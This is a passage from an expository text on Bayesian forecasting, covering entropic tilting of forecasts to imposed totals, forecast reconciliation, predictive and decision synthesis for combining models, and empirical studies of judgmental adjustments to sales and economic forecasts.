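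The tilt's effect on A's level is small and temporary. If 20 of A's variance of 100 comes from uncertainty about its level and 80 from noise, the tilt raises the level by only 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 units, so the forecast for the month after next is 102.4. This increase disappears when next month's sales of A and B arrive. The weights depend only on those two sales figures, so once the figures are known, every possible level gets the same weight and the update gives the same result as it would without the tilt.

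Tilting next month's total therefore acts much like an override, which suits a one-month promotion. If head office expects a lasting rise, the manager should add a shock to the level instead, or the forecasts will fall back as soon as the tilt expires.

### Percentiles and bounds

A forecast cannot always be tilted to a chosen mean. Company forecasters often fit a DLM to the logarithm of sales and estimate the variance as they go. Their forecasts of sales then have such heavy tails that the mean is infinite, and Tallman and West note that no tilt of the mean exists. Percentiles avoid this problem, and people usually find them easier to state.

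For percentiles the solution needs no search. The forecaster divides the possible totals into intervals and multiplies the probability of every outcome in an interval by

$$\frac{\text{probability required for the interval}}{\text{probability the model gave it}}$$

The model gives a probability of 0.91 to totals below 165 and 0.09 to totals above. To make 165 the median, the forecaster multiplies the density by 0.55 below 165 and by 5.6 above it. This creates a tenfold jump in the density at 165, which the forecaster did not intend by stating a median. Specifying a few more percentiles reduces such jumps.

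A condition can also be a bound. If head office says the mean total should be at least 165, the revised forecast is the same as for exactly 165, because the divergence grows as the mean moves further from 150. If the model's mean were already 170, the forecast would not change.

### Near-exact constraints and signs of conflict

Conditioning on a total is hard to compute when the forecast distributions are not normal. There is no simple formula for lognormal sales, or for linked counts of products that sell a few units a week. Using the normal formula in these cases can produce impossible forecasts. Suppose a slow seller has mean 2 and variance 4, and an independent product has mean 10 and variance 10. If the total is set to 3, the normal formula gives the slow seller a forecast of −0.6.

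A simple alternative is to simulate many outcomes and keep those whose total is close to $b$. In *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, West gives a version of this based on tilting. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that are close enough, and $p_S$ the probability that the model gives to $S$. The forecaster wants that probability to be $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. Tilting multiplies outcomes in $S$ by $e^\lambda$ and leaves the others alone, so after rescaling the condition is

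$$\frac{e^\lambda p_S}{e^\lambda p_S + 1 - p_S} = 1 - \epsilon, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-p_S)}{\epsilon\, p_S}$$

In the company example, $S$ is the set of outcomes with totals within one unit of 165, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The model gives these totals a probability of 0.029, so each outcome in $S$ gets about 3,300 times the weight of one outside it. Of 10,000 simulated months, about 290 share 99 per cent of the weight. The results are close to those from conditioning, but they depend mostly on those few hundred simulations.

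Forecasters measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, where the weights are first scaled to sum to one. Here it is about 300. Tilting only the mean to 165 leaves an effective sample size of about 1,650.

A small effective sample can mean that the constraint conflicts with the model. If someone imposed a total of 200, only about one simulated month in 300,000 would come within a unit of it. Tilting the mean to 200 would usually be impossible with 10,000 simulations, because the largest total would be about 193 and reweighting cannot raise an average above the largest value. The normal formula gives no such warning, since it produces forecasts of 140 and 60 with the same variances as before, 20. If the variances have to be estimated, there is some warning, because the conditional variances then grow with the distance between the imposed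 and expected totals.

A narrow window can make the sample small even when the imposed total does not conflict with the model. West's example has two lognormal products with medians of 7 and 14 and fairly strong positive dependence, and a window of half a per cent either side of the imposed total. Simulation kept 0.56 per cent of draws for a total of 14.7 and 1.36 per cent for 24.15. A total at the centre of this distribution would keep only about 1.6 per cent, so 24.15 hardly conflicts with the model, although West takes such low rates as a sign of how hard conditioning is. Comparing a total's rate with the rate at the centre is a more useful way to judge conflict than looking at the rate alone.

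The share of draws kept also falls as constraints are added. If each of five unrelated constraints keeps 2.9 per cent of the draws, all five together keep about one in 50 million.

Tallman and West offer a measure that doesn't depend on a window. The minimised divergence equals the expected log Bayes factor in favour of the tilted forecast if that forecast is true. For a mean of 165, the divergence is 0.9. A log Bayes factor of that size would raise the probability of the tilted forecast from 50 to roughly 71 per cent, so the tilted and original forecasts are not easy to tell apart. For a mean of 200, the divergence is 10, which would raise the probability from 50 to above 99.99 per cent.

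In one simulated example, the total of two lognormal series was tilted towards higher values. Raising its three quartiles by 5, 15 and 20 per cent respectively left an effective sample size of about 70 per cent of the original, while raising them by 15, 25 and 50 per cent left 17 per cent. When the two series tended to move in opposite directions, the smaller increases left only 53 per cent, because the total varied less and the same percentage increases were more surprising.

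None of these measures shows whether the constraint or the model is right. Robertson and colleagues found that constraints that badly distorted a model's forecasts sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes did not. A conflict is a reason to check where the constraint came from, because a manager who supplied it may have information that the model lacks, such as that a competitor is leaving.

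### Dividing a fixed order

Sometimes the imposed total limits the company's decision and has nothing to do with demand. Suppose the company has contracted to buy 165 units from a supplier who makes both products, and must decide how many of each to order. Its demand forecasts should stay as they are. It needs the two order quantities that add up to 165 and cost as little as possible if those forecasts are right.

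West sets this up as minimising an expected loss subject to the total. For squared errors, with the error on product $i$ divided by a chosen weight $w_i$, the constrained point forecast is

$$f_i = m_i + (b - M)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With equal weights, each product receives half of the 15 units, which gives 107.5 and 57.5. These forecasts don't reflect that A is harder to predict, because an extra unit adds equally to the squared error of either product. If the weights are the variances, the forecasts are again 112 and 53.

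The equal split is better if the original forecasts hold, with an expected squared error of 237.5 compared with 278 for 112 and 53. If total demand is 165, the split of 112 and 53 is better, with an expected squared error of 40 compared with 80.5. The forecaster therefore has to know whether 165 is the total demand or only the size of the order.

Other loss functions divide the order differently:

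| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 107.5 | 57.5 |
| Absolute error | 110 | 55 |
| Absolute percentage error | 113 | 52 |

For absolute error, the best forecasts lie at the same percentile of each product's distribution, here the 84th, which is one standard deviation above each mean. Percentage error puts more of the increase on A because a miss of 5 units is about 5 per cent of A's sales but 10 per cent of B's. Percentage error is undefined when sales are zero, so West gives an adjusted version for slow sellers. Under that version, the best constrained forecast for some products can be exactly zero.

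West applied the method to 100 stores, using a lognormal forecast of next month's revenue in one sector of consumer goods. The forecast total had a median of 4,775 in disguised units, and West imposed a total of 4,281, about 10% lower. The optimal forecasts under absolute error took almost no time to compute and were clearly lower than the stores' medians.

The expected loss was between 5.1 and 5.2 per store, or about 11 per cent of the median revenue, but the possible losses ran from about 2 to 12. West then set all the correlations between stores to zero. The optimal forecasts and the expected loss did not change, because they depend only on each store's own distribution, but the range of possible losses became much narrower. Stores share seasons and management policies, so they tend to miss their forecasts in the same month, and a model that treats them as independent greatly understates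 the risk of a bad month.

For example, suppose each of 100 stores has a loss with a standard deviation of 4. The average loss then has a standard deviation of 0.4 if the stores are independent, but 2.2 if every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.3. West therefore wants forecasters to examine the whole distribution of losses before acting on the forecast with the lowest average loss.

West acknowledges that the method does not account for how decisions based on a forecast affect the outcome. For example, if a store manager stocks only as many units as the forecast, sales cannot exceed the forecast, so the decision changes the distribution from which it was derived. West regards accounting for this effect as an important extension that forecasters have neglected, though Harrison and a colleague raised the idea in 1980.

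### Forecasts that have to add up

In a large organisation, totals for products add up to totals for categories, then stores, then regions. If separate models forecast each level, the results seldom agree, and making them agree is called forecast reconciliation.

*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) reviews the main approaches. A bottom-up forecast adds the lowest-level forecasts, which gives the company a total of 150. A top-down forecast starts from head office's 165 and divides it between the products, perhaps in their usual ratio of two to one, which gives 110 and 55. Each approach discards one set of forecasts.

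Minimum trace, a widely used alternative, adjusts all the forecasts at once to minimise the sum of their error variances after reconciliation. If the errors are uncorrelated and head office's have a variance of 25, the reconciled forecasts are 110 and 52.5, with a total of 162.5, the same as when head office's figure is treated as a noisy reading. This agreement shows that reconciliation assumes every number is a genuine forecast whose errors average zero. A sales target set high to motivate staff does not meet that assumption, and reconciling with it would raise every product's forecast for no good reason.

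Comiskey's own method is for counts and proportions, which normal distributions fit badly. It combines the lowest-level forecast distributions into a distribution for each total, then tilts that distribution so that its mean matches the mean of a separate forecast for the total. Tilting is convenient for counts because a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for them, remains Poisson with a new mean.

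Comiskey tested this on weekly syphilis cases in the United States by state, region and nation, with 26 weeks held back. The error score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Adding up the state forecasts without tilting gave a national error five times that of an established reconciliation method. With tilting, the national error was 4 per cent higher than that method's, and the two methods did not differ significantly over the whole hierarchy.

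So the tilt corrected a bad bottom-up forecast but did not beat the existing method. It also leaves the lowest-level forecasts unchanged. In the company's case, the total would move to 165 while A and B stayed at 100 and 50, so the means would no longer add up. Getting consistent figures for each product would require tilting the products jointly, as in the earlier example.

### Conditional forecasts of the economy

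Economists routinely impose values on forecasts, most often a path for interest rates. The usual model is a vector autoregression. In 1984 Doan, Litterman and Sims used the correlations in such a model to work out what a known future value of one variable implies for the others. In 1999 Waggoner and Zha allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Robertson and colleagues offered tilting as a simpler substitute. They simulated 10,000 forecasts once, then reweighted them to agree with the interest rates implied by futures prices. They could also impose conditions from economic theory, such as a rule linking interest rates to inflation and output, without refitting the model.

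Later work uses tilting to add information from better-placed people and models. *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* (Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2014) adds outside estimates of the current quarter, which is where the economists Sims interviewed thought experts had their advantage. *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy* (Tallman and Zaman, 2018) adds long-run survey forecasts as well as current-quarter estimates.

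West's objection applies fully when the imposed value is a policy. If interest rates and inflation have usually been high together, a model conditioned on high rates will forecast that inflation is likely to be high too. A committee considering a rise in rates wants to know how far the rise would bring inflation down. Tilting the mean of the interest rate uses the same correlations and gives the same misleading result. Economists sometimes defend such forecasts for small policy changes, arguing that people would not change their behaviour in response.

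*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, including West, 2025) applies tilting to the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff write about how the economy might depart from their main forecast. The published scenarios give a single figure for growth and no range. The paper treats this figure as a median and tilts the main forecast to match it, to get a full distribution for each scenario. It then combines the scenarios to match a statistical forecast of risk, a step that belongs with the methods for combining complete forecasts.

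In December 2018 the staff expected growth of 2.4 per cent for 2019. Three of the alternative scenarios, with growth between 1.5 and 3.1 per cent, left effective samples of about 70 to 85 per cent. The fourth, a recession that began in the financial system, had growth of −0.7 per cent and left an effective sample of 0.6 per cent. The percentile formula implies that the main forecast gave growth that low a probability of only about 0.15 per cent.

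The tilted recession forecast has a 15th percentile of −1.0 per cent and an 85th percentile of 3.1 per cent. Tilting squeezes half of the probability into the region below the new median, while the other half keeps the shape of the original forecast. The recession scenario therefore includes a 15 per cent chance of growth above 3.1 per cent, which the staff surely did not intend.

Tilting works better when the scenario specifies more than a median. In the December 2007 forecasts, a credit-crunch scenario had median growth of about −0.4 per cent. Tilting to that median alone put the 85th percentile at 2.0 per cent. When Adrian and colleagues also fixed the 15th and 85th percentiles, assuming the same spread as in the main forecast, the 85th fell to 0.9 per cent. For a scenario that conflicts with the main forecast as badly as the 2018 recession did, they suggest that staff might do better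 to assess the scenario's whole distribution directly. The main forecast contains too few outcomes of that kind to reweight.

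## Combining several forecasts with the decision in view

People sometimes express their judgement as a complete forecast. Suppose the sales manager gives the company's buyer a full distribution for next week's sales, and an analyst with a different model gives another. The buyer can't add either to the routine model as a shock, because each already includes its author's view of the level and the noise, and both may be based partly on sales figures that the model has already used. The buyer has to decide how far to trust each forecaster and how much their information overlaps.

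### Forecasts as evidence

West worked on this problem in the 1980s and early 1990s, building on work by Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest, Mark Schervish and others. In what statisticians call expert opinion analysis, the decision-maker treats experts' forecasts as data. An "expert" can be a person, an institution or a model.

McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, summarise the theory and build on it. The decision-maker has a prior $p(y)$ for the outcome and receives forecast densities $h_1, \dots, h_J$. Bayes' theorem would need the probability of receiving exactly these curves for each possible outcome, which nobody can state. The theory asks only for the prior and for the decision-maker's expectation of the product of the forecast densities, written $m(z) = E[\prod_j h_j(z_j)]$. There are then Bayesian models, consistent with both,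 in which the posterior is

$$p(y \mid h_1, \dots, h_J) = \int \alpha(y \mid z)\, \prod_{j=1}^{J} h_j(z_j)\; dz$$

The synthesis function $\alpha(y \mid z)$ is what the decision-maker would believe about sales if each forecaster had named a single figure, $z_j$. Forecasters actually give distributions, so the formula averages $\alpha$ over the figures they consider possible. A computer can do this by drawing one figure from each forecast, drawing sales from $\alpha$ given those figures, and repeating.

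This is Bayesian predictive synthesis, which requires only that averaging $\alpha$ over $m(z)$ give back the prior. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools*, accept that different decision-makers will have different ideal forms of $\alpha$. The theory therefore justifies a large family of rules, and the decision-maker still has to judge the forecasters.

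### Bias, precision and overlap

Suppose the buyer's prior for sales has mean 100 and variance 100. The manager's figures usually run 5 units too high. Apart from this bias, the buyer expects an exact figure from either the manager or the analyst to have an error variance of 50. This week the manager's forecast has mean 125 and the analyst's has mean 120, each with a stated variance of 25.

If all the distributions are normal, the synthesis is a regression of sales on the forecasts:

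$$E(y) = f + \sum_j \theta_j (h_j - m_j), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y) = v + \sum_j \theta_j^2 H_j$$

Here $f$ is the prior mean, $h_j$ and $H_j$ are now the mean and variance of forecast $j$, and $m_j$ is the mean the buyer expected that forecaster to give (105 for the manager and 100 for the analyst). The coefficients $\theta_j$ and the residual variance $v$ come from the buyer's assumptions about errors.

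| Forecasts used | Coefficient on each | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 0.67 | 113.3 | 6.7 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.40 | 116.0 | 5.3 |
| Both, with errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.34 | 113.8 | 6.1 |

If the manager and the analyst talk to the same customers, the second forecast raises the mean by only half a unit. An average of the two distributions would not account for this overlap. Its mean would also be between 120 and 125, whatever the weights, so it could not correct for both forecasters being too optimistic.

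The buyer doesn't have to know the biases in advance. McAlinn and West make the synthesis function a DLM with the forecasters' figures as predictors:

$$y_t = \theta_{0t} + \sum_j \theta_{jt} z_{jt} + \nu_t$$

The coefficients drift over time at a rate set by a discount factor, so the synthesis can adapt when a forecaster improves or two forecasters begin to copy each other. Because the exact figures $z_{jt}$ are unseen, the usual updating equations are not enough, so McAlinn and West estimate them together with the coefficients by simulation. They applied the method to quarterly US inflation and report better forecasts, as well as biases and dependencies that changed over time. They also argue for a separate synthesis for each forecasting goal, and West reports that refitting for each horizon worked better than using one model for all horizons.

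### Averaging by past fit

The more traditional method is Bayesian model averaging, which mixes the forecasts in proportion to each model's probability:

$$p(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, p_j(y)$$

The probabilities $\pi_j$ come from Bayes factors, so they are higher for models whose one-step-ahead forecasts gave high density to past outcomes. Mixing forecasts with these probabilities as weights is a special case of predictive synthesis in which the weights don't depend on the forecast values and nobody corrects the forecasts before mixing them.

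With enough data, the weight nearly always ends up on a single model. If the data favour one model over another by an average factor of only 1.1 a week, the odds after 100 weeks are nearly 14,000 to 1. Putting the weight on one model is appropriate if one of the models is true and the world is stable. West objects that forecasters who use dynamic models expect change, including changes in which model is relevant. A model that forecasts well one step ahead may do poorly at longer horizons.

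In model averaging, the weights always add up to one, so they cannot show that every model is bad. Predictive synthesis can include a baseline, which is a deliberately wide forecast. A growing weight on the baseline indicates that the other forecasts are failing. The baseline resembles the synthetic alternative in West's monitor.

The weights can also depend on the outcome being forecast. In 2013 West came across a Bank of England report by George Kapetanios and colleagues, who gave one model more weight where inflation was high and another more weight where it was low. He told Lopes and Ascolani that the example convinced him but he could see no Bayesian rationale for the method. Discussions with Kenichiro McAlinn, then a doctoral student, led him back to expert opinion analysis, which justified almost the same construction with models in place of experts.

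### When the more accurate forecast costs more

None of these methods depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose weekly sales are always either 100 or 130, and a surge to 130 happens in one week in four. The probability of a surge is 15 per cent under model A and 45 per cent under model B. The buyer loses £4 on each missed sale and £1 on each unsold unit, so ordering 130 is worthwhile whenever the probability of a surge exceeds 20 per cent.

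| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of a surge | 15% | 45% |
| Best order according to the model | 100 | 130 |
| Loss in a surge | £120 | £0 |
| Loss in an ordinary week | £0 | £30 |
| True average loss per week | £30 | £22.50 |

Model A's surge probability is wrong by 10 percentage points and the other model's by 20. After 100 weeks with 25 surges, the Bayes factor in favour of model A is 178. Model averaging then gives a surge probability of 15.2 per cent, so the buyer orders 100. A plain average of the two models gives 30 per cent and leads to the better order, because model A's probability is on the wrong side of the buyer's threshold.

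### Adding decisions to the weights

Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, extend predictive synthesis to cases like this. Let $x$ now stand for the decision, and $x_j$ for the decision that would be best if model $j$ were right. The combined distribution is

$$f(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{j=0}^{J} \pi_j\, \exp\{\tau(x)'\, s_j(y, x_j)\}\; p_j(y \mid x)$$

where $j = 0$ is the baseline. The score $s_j(y, x_j)$ measures how well model $j$'s decision would turn out if the outcome were $y$. It can have several parts, such as profit and risk, and $\tau(x)$ sets their importance. The method works as follows.

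1. Find each model's best decision, $x_j$.
2. Set the initial weights $\pi_j$ from the models' records, which can include the results of their past decisions.
3. Calculate the expected score under the initial mixture, and choose a slightly higher target.
4. Find the $\tau(x)$ that reaches the target while changing the mixture as little as possible. This is entropic tilting, applied to models and outcomes together.
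5. Choose the final decision that has the highest expected utility under the tilted mixture.

Decisions thus enter twice, through past results in step 2 and through expected results in steps 3 and 4. In their study of investments, Tallman and West update the initial weights by

$$\pi_{t,j} \propto \pi_{t-1,j}^{\,\gamma}\, \exp\{\tau_{t-1}'\, s_{t-1,j}\}$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$, so that old results fade.

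In the surge example, suppose the score is minus the loss in pounds and $\tau$ is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration. Model B saves £7.50 a week on average, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ the record has an effective length of about 20 weeks. The odds in favour of B therefore average around $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5 to 1. The probability of a surge under the mixture is then about 40 per cent, and the buyer orders 130.

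The tilt also changes each model's probability of a surge. It lowers model A's from 15 to 5 per cent because A's order does badly in a surge, and raises model B's from 45 to 52 per cent because B's order does well in one. The expected loss drops from £16.80 to £12.70, although neither model's order has changed and the tilt doesn't affect what customers will buy. Tallman and West recommend targets only modestly above the initial score, so a value of 0.01 is too strong by their standards, but a small tilt shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

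### Two demonstrations

Tallman and West's simplest test uses ten simulated observations and three regression models. The task is to choose a control setting that brings an outcome close to a target without moving far from the current setting. Model averaging puts about 95 per cent of the weight on the model with the right variables.

| Method | Chosen setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 1.09 | 1.21 |
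| Equal weights | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Predictive decision synthesis | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Under the true equation, the best setting is about 1.04, with a loss of about 0.41. Model averaging did worse than equal weights, as in the surge example, because the favoured model's estimates from ten points led to too large a move. This is one simulated data set, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

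The second test covers 13 currencies and market indices over 325 trading days from January 2009. It pairs each of three forecasting models with two target returns, giving six combinations of forecast and decision. Model averaging always gives equal weight to two combinations that share a forecasting model, because it does not distinguish between them. Decision synthesis earned a higher return than model averaging, and a higher return relative to risk.

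This comparison is imperfect because model averaging always targeted a return of 0.1 per cent a day, while decision synthesis could target anything from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, in a period when markets mostly rose. Much of the gain also came from one bet against the euro in late 2009. Weighting by past scores alone did worse than model averaging, which Tallman and West attribute mainly to the limits they had placed on $\tau$. In *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios* (2024), they develop the application further and argue that investors who forecast returns in order to choose portfolios should let that choice guide how they combine models.

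### Setting interest rates

A central bank's decision is harder to handle because the interest rate affects the outcomes the models forecast. Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, applied the method to this problem using quarterly American data from 1973 to mid-2022. For each quarter from 1992 onward, they used it to calculate a recommended path of interest rates for the next eight quarters.

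They used two vector autoregressions. The smaller contains output, prices and the interest rate. The larger adds investment, share prices and a credit spread, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The baseline forecast is centred on the mixture of the two and has twice the mixture's variance. For the interest rate they used a "shadow rate", which can go below zero to represent other ways of loosening policy.

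The policymaker's utility penalises missed targets and abrupt changes in rates:

$$U = -\sum_{h=1}^{8} \left\{\theta(y_h - 2)^2 + (1-\theta)(g_h - 2.5)^2 + (x_h - x_{h-1})^2\right\}$$

Here $y_h$ is inflation, $g_h$ is growth and $x_h$ is the interest rate, all in per cent, $h$ quarters ahead. The weight $\theta$ balances inflation against growth. To score the models, Chernis and colleagues used bounded versions of the same goals, so that one extreme outcome could not dominate the scores.

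To reduce the risk of mistaking past correlations for effects of policy, Chernis and colleagues attribute each proposed path to shocks in monetary policy, which they separate from other shocks by assumptions about the direction of their effects. They also multiply each model's weight by the probability density that the model gave to the proposed path:

$$\pi_{tj}(x_t) \propto \pi_{tj}\; p_{tj}(x_t)$$

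If the path would be very unusual under both regressions, the baseline gains weight and the forecast becomes less certain. This matters because people may change their behaviour when policy departs far from past practice, and the models' estimates would then no longer apply.

The comparison with model averaging gave different results in different periods:

| Period | Model averaging | Decision synthesis |
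|---|---|---|
| 2003 to the financial crisis | Rapid increases | Close to the actual gradual increases, but slower at first |
| The crisis and its aftermath | Huge immediate cuts, then repeated calls for increases | Faster cuts than the actual ones, then similar to actual policy from 2010 |
| From 2014 | Mostly cuts, while actual rates mostly rose | Similar, but with higher rates during the inflation after the pandemic |

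In the 1990s, neither method's recommendations differed from actual policy in a consistent way. Over the whole period, both methods' recommended changes were usually larger than those the Federal Reserve made.

The methods also favoured different models. After the crisis began, model averaging put nearly all its weight on the larger regression. Decision synthesis gave most weight to the smaller one from 1997 to 2017, and its narrower forecasts led to milder advice. The tilt contributed little to this difference; before the pandemic, it left an effective sample size of 90 to 95 per cent. Most of the difference came from the discounted record and the weight given to plausible interest rate paths, so the study provides little evidence on whether tilting towards good expected decisions is useful.

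Expected utility was higher under decision synthesis in virtually every quarter, but each method calculated it from its own forecast distribution. The surge example shows how a tilt can raise this figure without improving actual outcomes. Higher expected utility means that the policymaker would have felt more confident. It does not show that inflation or growth would have been closer to target. Nobody can observe what the economy would have done under the advised rates. Chernis and colleagues point out that the advice from decision synthesis was less extreme and usually closer to actual policy, which makes it more believable, but they warn that past decisions were not necessarily good.

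### Combining scenarios

Adrian and colleagues, including West, also combine forecasts in their scenario work. They tilt the main forecast towards each scenario, then look for the mixture of scenarios that best matches a statistical forecast of risk. West told Lopes and Ascolani that scenarios have an economic explanation that people can discuss, while statistical models respond better to unexpected change. The method is related to decision synthesis but is meant to connect these two kinds of forecast.

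A simplified version needs only one probability. Suppose the main scenario implies a 5 per cent chance that output will fall, a recession scenario implies 60 per cent, and the statistical model gives 16 per cent. A weight of 20 per cent on the recession scenario reproduces the model's figure, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16. If the model's figure were 70 per cent, no mixture could match it, and staff would need to write a more severe scenario.

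The weight of 20 per cent measures agreement with the statistical model. It is the probability of the recession story only if that model is sound and no other story would explain the same risk. The method answers only part of Taylor's objection that scenarios cannot supply a baseline distribution, because it can weight the scenarios but takes the baseline from a separate model.

In the interview, updated in January 2026, West described scenario forecasting and decision synthesis for central banks as work in progress. Chernis and colleagues likewise call their study a first step towards tests with more models.

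### Whether goals should affect beliefs

In standard Bayesian decision theory, a person first decides how probable each outcome is and then considers what each would cost. The cost of running out of stock does not affect how many customers will come. Letting it influence the forecast risks wishful thinking and would lead two departments with different costs to assign different probabilities to the same event.

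In the surge example, decision synthesis led to the right order, but its final probability of a surge was 44 per cent when the true probability was 25. A finance department that used this figure to forecast revenue would expect too much. Tallman and West say that the mixture is "not a traditional predictive distribution". They also show that, among all distributions within a given divergence of the initial mixture, the tilted one has the highest expected utility, so it is the most optimistic of them. A cautious buyer could reverse the sign of $\tau$ to find the most pessimistic. In the example this gives a surge probability of 38 per cent, so the buyer would still order 130.

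West replies that people build models for particular uses, and that a model with a high statistical score may not be the best one for a decision. He told Lopes and Ascolani that this means accepting different analyses for different goals. Model averaging, though supposedly neutral, also suits a particular goal, because it gives more weight to models whose one-step forecasts assigned high density to what happened. A bank concerned with inflation two years ahead has no special reason to prefer that measure.

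West supports the point with monthly returns on 30 mutual funds. He searched millions of patterns of dependence between the funds, once for those with high posterior probability and once for those that produced the highest investment returns. The second search found sparser patterns, in which many funds were linked only through a single growth fund. The two goals clearly lead to different models, but the higher returns are weaker evidence because West measured them over the same period he used to choose the 1,000 best patterns, and some would have done well by luck.

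In an outside review, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022), Martin, Frazier and colleagues call decision synthesis a sound framework for combining forecasts. But they say predictive synthesis remains tied to a likelihood-type approach, because it takes in forecasts from models fitted in the usual way. They suggest combining it with methods that also fit each model to the user's goal. *General Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2024) instead has experts forecast the losses that would follow from each action, and the decision-maker combines those forecasts directly. The evidence for this method so far comes from simulations.

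The objection is stronger against the tilt than against the use of past decisions. If orders based on model B have cost less than those based on model A for two years, that is a fact about the models, and a buyer who must rely on one of them should use that fact. The tilt adds no such fact. It gives more probability to outcomes in which the chosen decisions would do well, and only better results in practice can justify it. The two demonstrations and the monetary policy study do not yet establish such results.

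A buyer with 100 weeks of records could handle the surge example without letting goals affect beliefs. The records would show that surges happen a quarter of the time, so the buyer could correct both models and order 130. When the record is long enough, correcting the forecast is better because every department can then use it. Forecasters dealing with 13 assets or a whole economy can't correct every error, so they need to know which errors lead to large losses. They can still use the untilted mixture for publication and monitoring, and use the tilted one only for the decision whose losses went into it.

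## What the record shows about human adjustments

The examples so far have assumed whether the sales manager's news was true. Forecasters have adjusted statistical forecasts for decades, and some organisations kept both the original and the adjusted figures, so researchers can compare each with the outcome. Most of the sales adjustments the researchers studied were overrides, which leave the model unchanged, so the record is better evidence about people's information and habits than about Bayesian intervention.

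### Forecasts before and after adjustment

Mathews and Diamantopoulos began a series of such comparisons in 1986. *Managerial intervention in forecasting. An empirical investigation of forecast manipulation* covered 281 products whose managers had revised the sales forecasts of a smoothing model, which gives recent sales more weight than old ones. *Judgemental revision of sales forecasts* (1989) followed the revisions over six quarterly forecasts. All four studies in the series used data from the same company. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) summarises the series as showing that revision tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, but also to introduce bias.

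Economists had often compared forecasters who adjust their models with forecasters who don't, but this comparison mixes the effect of judgement with differences between the models. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, avoided this problem in 1990. Four prominent forecasters gave him their published forecasts for about three years, along with the forecasts the same models had produced without adjustment.

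Adjustment improved 62 per cent of the 841 forecasts for the next quarter, and between 55 and 68 per cent for each forecaster. It also lowered the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and variable, so a few large errors did not cancel out the frequent small gains. For forecasts two years ahead, it lowered the error in 45 of the 71 combinations. However, the 841 forecasts cover at most 13 quarters, and errors in related variables tend to occur together, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

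In the largest of these studies, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts with outcomes at four supply-chain companies, and found that adjustment improved average accuracy at three of them. The 2006 paper is an earlier version whose detailed figures may differ from the published ones. Three of the companies manufactured pharmaceuticals, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. Staff reviewed a computer's forecasts at regular meetings and changed between 61 and 92 per cent of them at each manufacturer, but only 8 to 14 per cent at the retailer.

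The table gives errors as percentages of actual sales. The last column is for a naive forecast that simply repeats the latest sales figure.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Mean error of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 | 39.8 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 | 41.4 |
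| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 | 27.6 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 | 24.5 |

For upward and downward adjustments combined, the manufacturers' mean error fell from about 37 to 34 per cent, while the retailer's rose from about 36 to 49 per cent. On this measure, all of the gains came from downward adjustments.

### Too large, or in the wrong direction

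McNees measured each adjustment against the error it was meant to correct:

$$J = \frac{\text{published forecast} - \text{mechanical forecast}}{\text{outcome} - \text{mechanical forecast}}$$

If the company's model forecasts 100 units and sales are 130, raising the forecast to 125 gives $J = 25/30$, or 0.83. A value of 1 means the adjusted forecast was exactly right, and any value between 0 and 2 means the adjustment reduced the error. Raising the forecast to 165 would give 2.17, and the published forecast would miss by 35 units instead of the model's 30.

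| Value of $J$ | Meaning | Share of adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Wrong direction | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | Right direction, too small | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | Too large, but still an improvement | 17% |
| Above 2 | So large that it did harm | 11% |

McNees concluded that forecasters adjust too much, because a smaller adjustment would have been better in 54 per cent of cases. But nearly half of those cases were adjustments in the wrong direction. Of the adjustments in the right direction, about 62 per cent were too small. Forecasters can't tell in advance which adjustments will be in the wrong direction, so his advice to shrink them all may still be right. He also calculated the fixed weight on each forecaster's adjustments that would have minimised squared error. By a lenient test, 32 of the 71 combinations had a weight clearly below 1, and 13 had a weight clearly above 1.

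The direction of adjustments was also the main problem at the four companies. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size and counted how often sales fell on the side of the computer's forecast that the staff expected.

| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

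They suggest that staff make small changes when their information is weak, in which case a company could forbid small adjustments. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later data by removing the smaller half of the adjustments. This lowered the median error for upward adjustments but slightly raised it for downward ones, and it raised the manufacturers' mean error in both directions. Small downward adjustments were often in the right direction but not large enough.

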